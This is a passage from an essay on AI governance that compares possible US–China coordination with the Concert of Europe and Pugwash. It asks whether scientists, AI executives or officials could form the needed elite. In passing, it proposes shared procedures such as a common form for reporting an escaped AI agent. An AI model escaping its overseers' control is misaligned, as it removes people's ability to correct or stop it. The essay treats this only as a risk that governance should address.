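The habit of calling conferences outlasted the Concert's founders and the friendships they had formed. Ambassadors did the work, as they did at the London conference on Belgium. Pugwash has kept meeting for even longer than the founders did, but a state loses nothing by ignoring it, whereas ignoring a conference of the great powers meant letting the others decide.

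### Ideas that wait for a leader

Scientists may matter without replacing statesmen, by preparing ideas that leaders use once they want an agreement. Adler and Haas compare this with evolution. Someone invents a policy, it spreads, politicians select it, and it persists. Unlike an extinct species, an idea that politicians reject can come back, because people keep a record of it.

The sealed seismic stations that Pugwash scientists proposed in 1962 fit this description. The 1963 treaty did not include them, but the comprehensive test ban of 1996 set up a worldwide network of monitoring stations. That network had other origins too, but the idea of letting instruments do part of the inspectors' work had been available for more than thirty years.

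This position is hard to disprove. Its supporters can say that the leader was ready when a proposal succeeds and wasn't ready when one fails. A fair test is whether leaders could have got the idea elsewhere. They could have got the ideas of limiting missile defence and keeping nuclear weapons under human control from American officials, who were already proposing both to the other side. Neff's plan passes the test because neither government had proposed it.

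Ideas about AI may also become outdated before governments act on them. The physicists' argument about missile defence was as relevant in 1972 as in 1964, but AI models may already have crossed some of the lines that IDAIS drew in March 2024. Lascurettes's reading of the Concert suggests that agreements on procedure would last longer. Its founders agreed first on procedure: the great powers would decide together, none would change borders alone, and they would meet when trouble came. They said little about which particular changes they would allow, so the arrangement could deal with Greece and Belgium, neither of which existed as a state in 1815. He thinks they would have achieved much less if they had begun with which changes to allow.

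For AI, that would mean preparing a common form for reporting an escaped agent, a list of whom to contact in each capital, or a method that lets both countries' testers run the same evaluation. Such procedures do not become obsolete when a better model appears. They also require little of either government, so they would not by themselves slow anything down.

### Could company chiefs or officials be the missing elite?

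The heads of the leading AI companies resemble the statesmen of 1815 in some ways. There are few of them, several have known each other for years, and they control the technology that people are worried about. Amodei could halt a training run at Anthropic without asking a minister, whereas Velikhov and von Hippel had no such authority over missiles.

Several AI executives, at least on the American side, have also called for a slower pace of development. But they are competitors, and an agreement among them to slow down might break competition law. Their ties to their Chinese counterparts are also weak, and the quarrel over copied models has not helped. If a Chinese executive promised a foreign rival to delay a model, Beijing could overrule the promise.

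A concert of company chiefs would also leave out nearly everyone else, a fault it would share with the Concert of Europe. *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System* links the solidarity its members invoked to patterns of inclusion and exclusion. Poles, and Italians under Austrian rule, had little reason to admire it. Lascurettes finds that agreement on the Concert's rules hardly reached beyond a small elite, which became a weakness once leaders had to answer to their publics. Executives who decided privately how fast to build AI would start with less legitimacy than Metternich, who at least represented a state.

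Officials who meet often are better candidates to replace that solidarity, because they have the authority that scientists lack. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, notes that scholars have applied the idea of a concert to the détente between Washington and Moscow, whose leaders shared neither a culture nor a political system. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and Bessent leads for Washington on both trade and AI. According to Lascurettes, members of the Concert often broke a deadlock by making a concession on another issue. Bessent, unlike a panel of computer scientists, could do the same, but there is a risk that he could give up a safety measure for a better trade deal.

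American officials would not stay in office long enough to form much of an elite. Metternich ran Austrian foreign policy from 1809 to 1848, and Nesselrode was Russia's foreign minister for forty years. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, dealt with six presidents. An American cabinet secretary rarely lasts more than one administration, so Chinese officials would have to keep getting to know new counterparts.

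Scientists can help maintain continuity when governments change, since elections do not remove them from their posts. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang have worked together since 2023 and could still be doing so under the next American president. If new officials ask, they can explain what the other side said three years earlier, which proposals it rejected and what its terms mean in translation.
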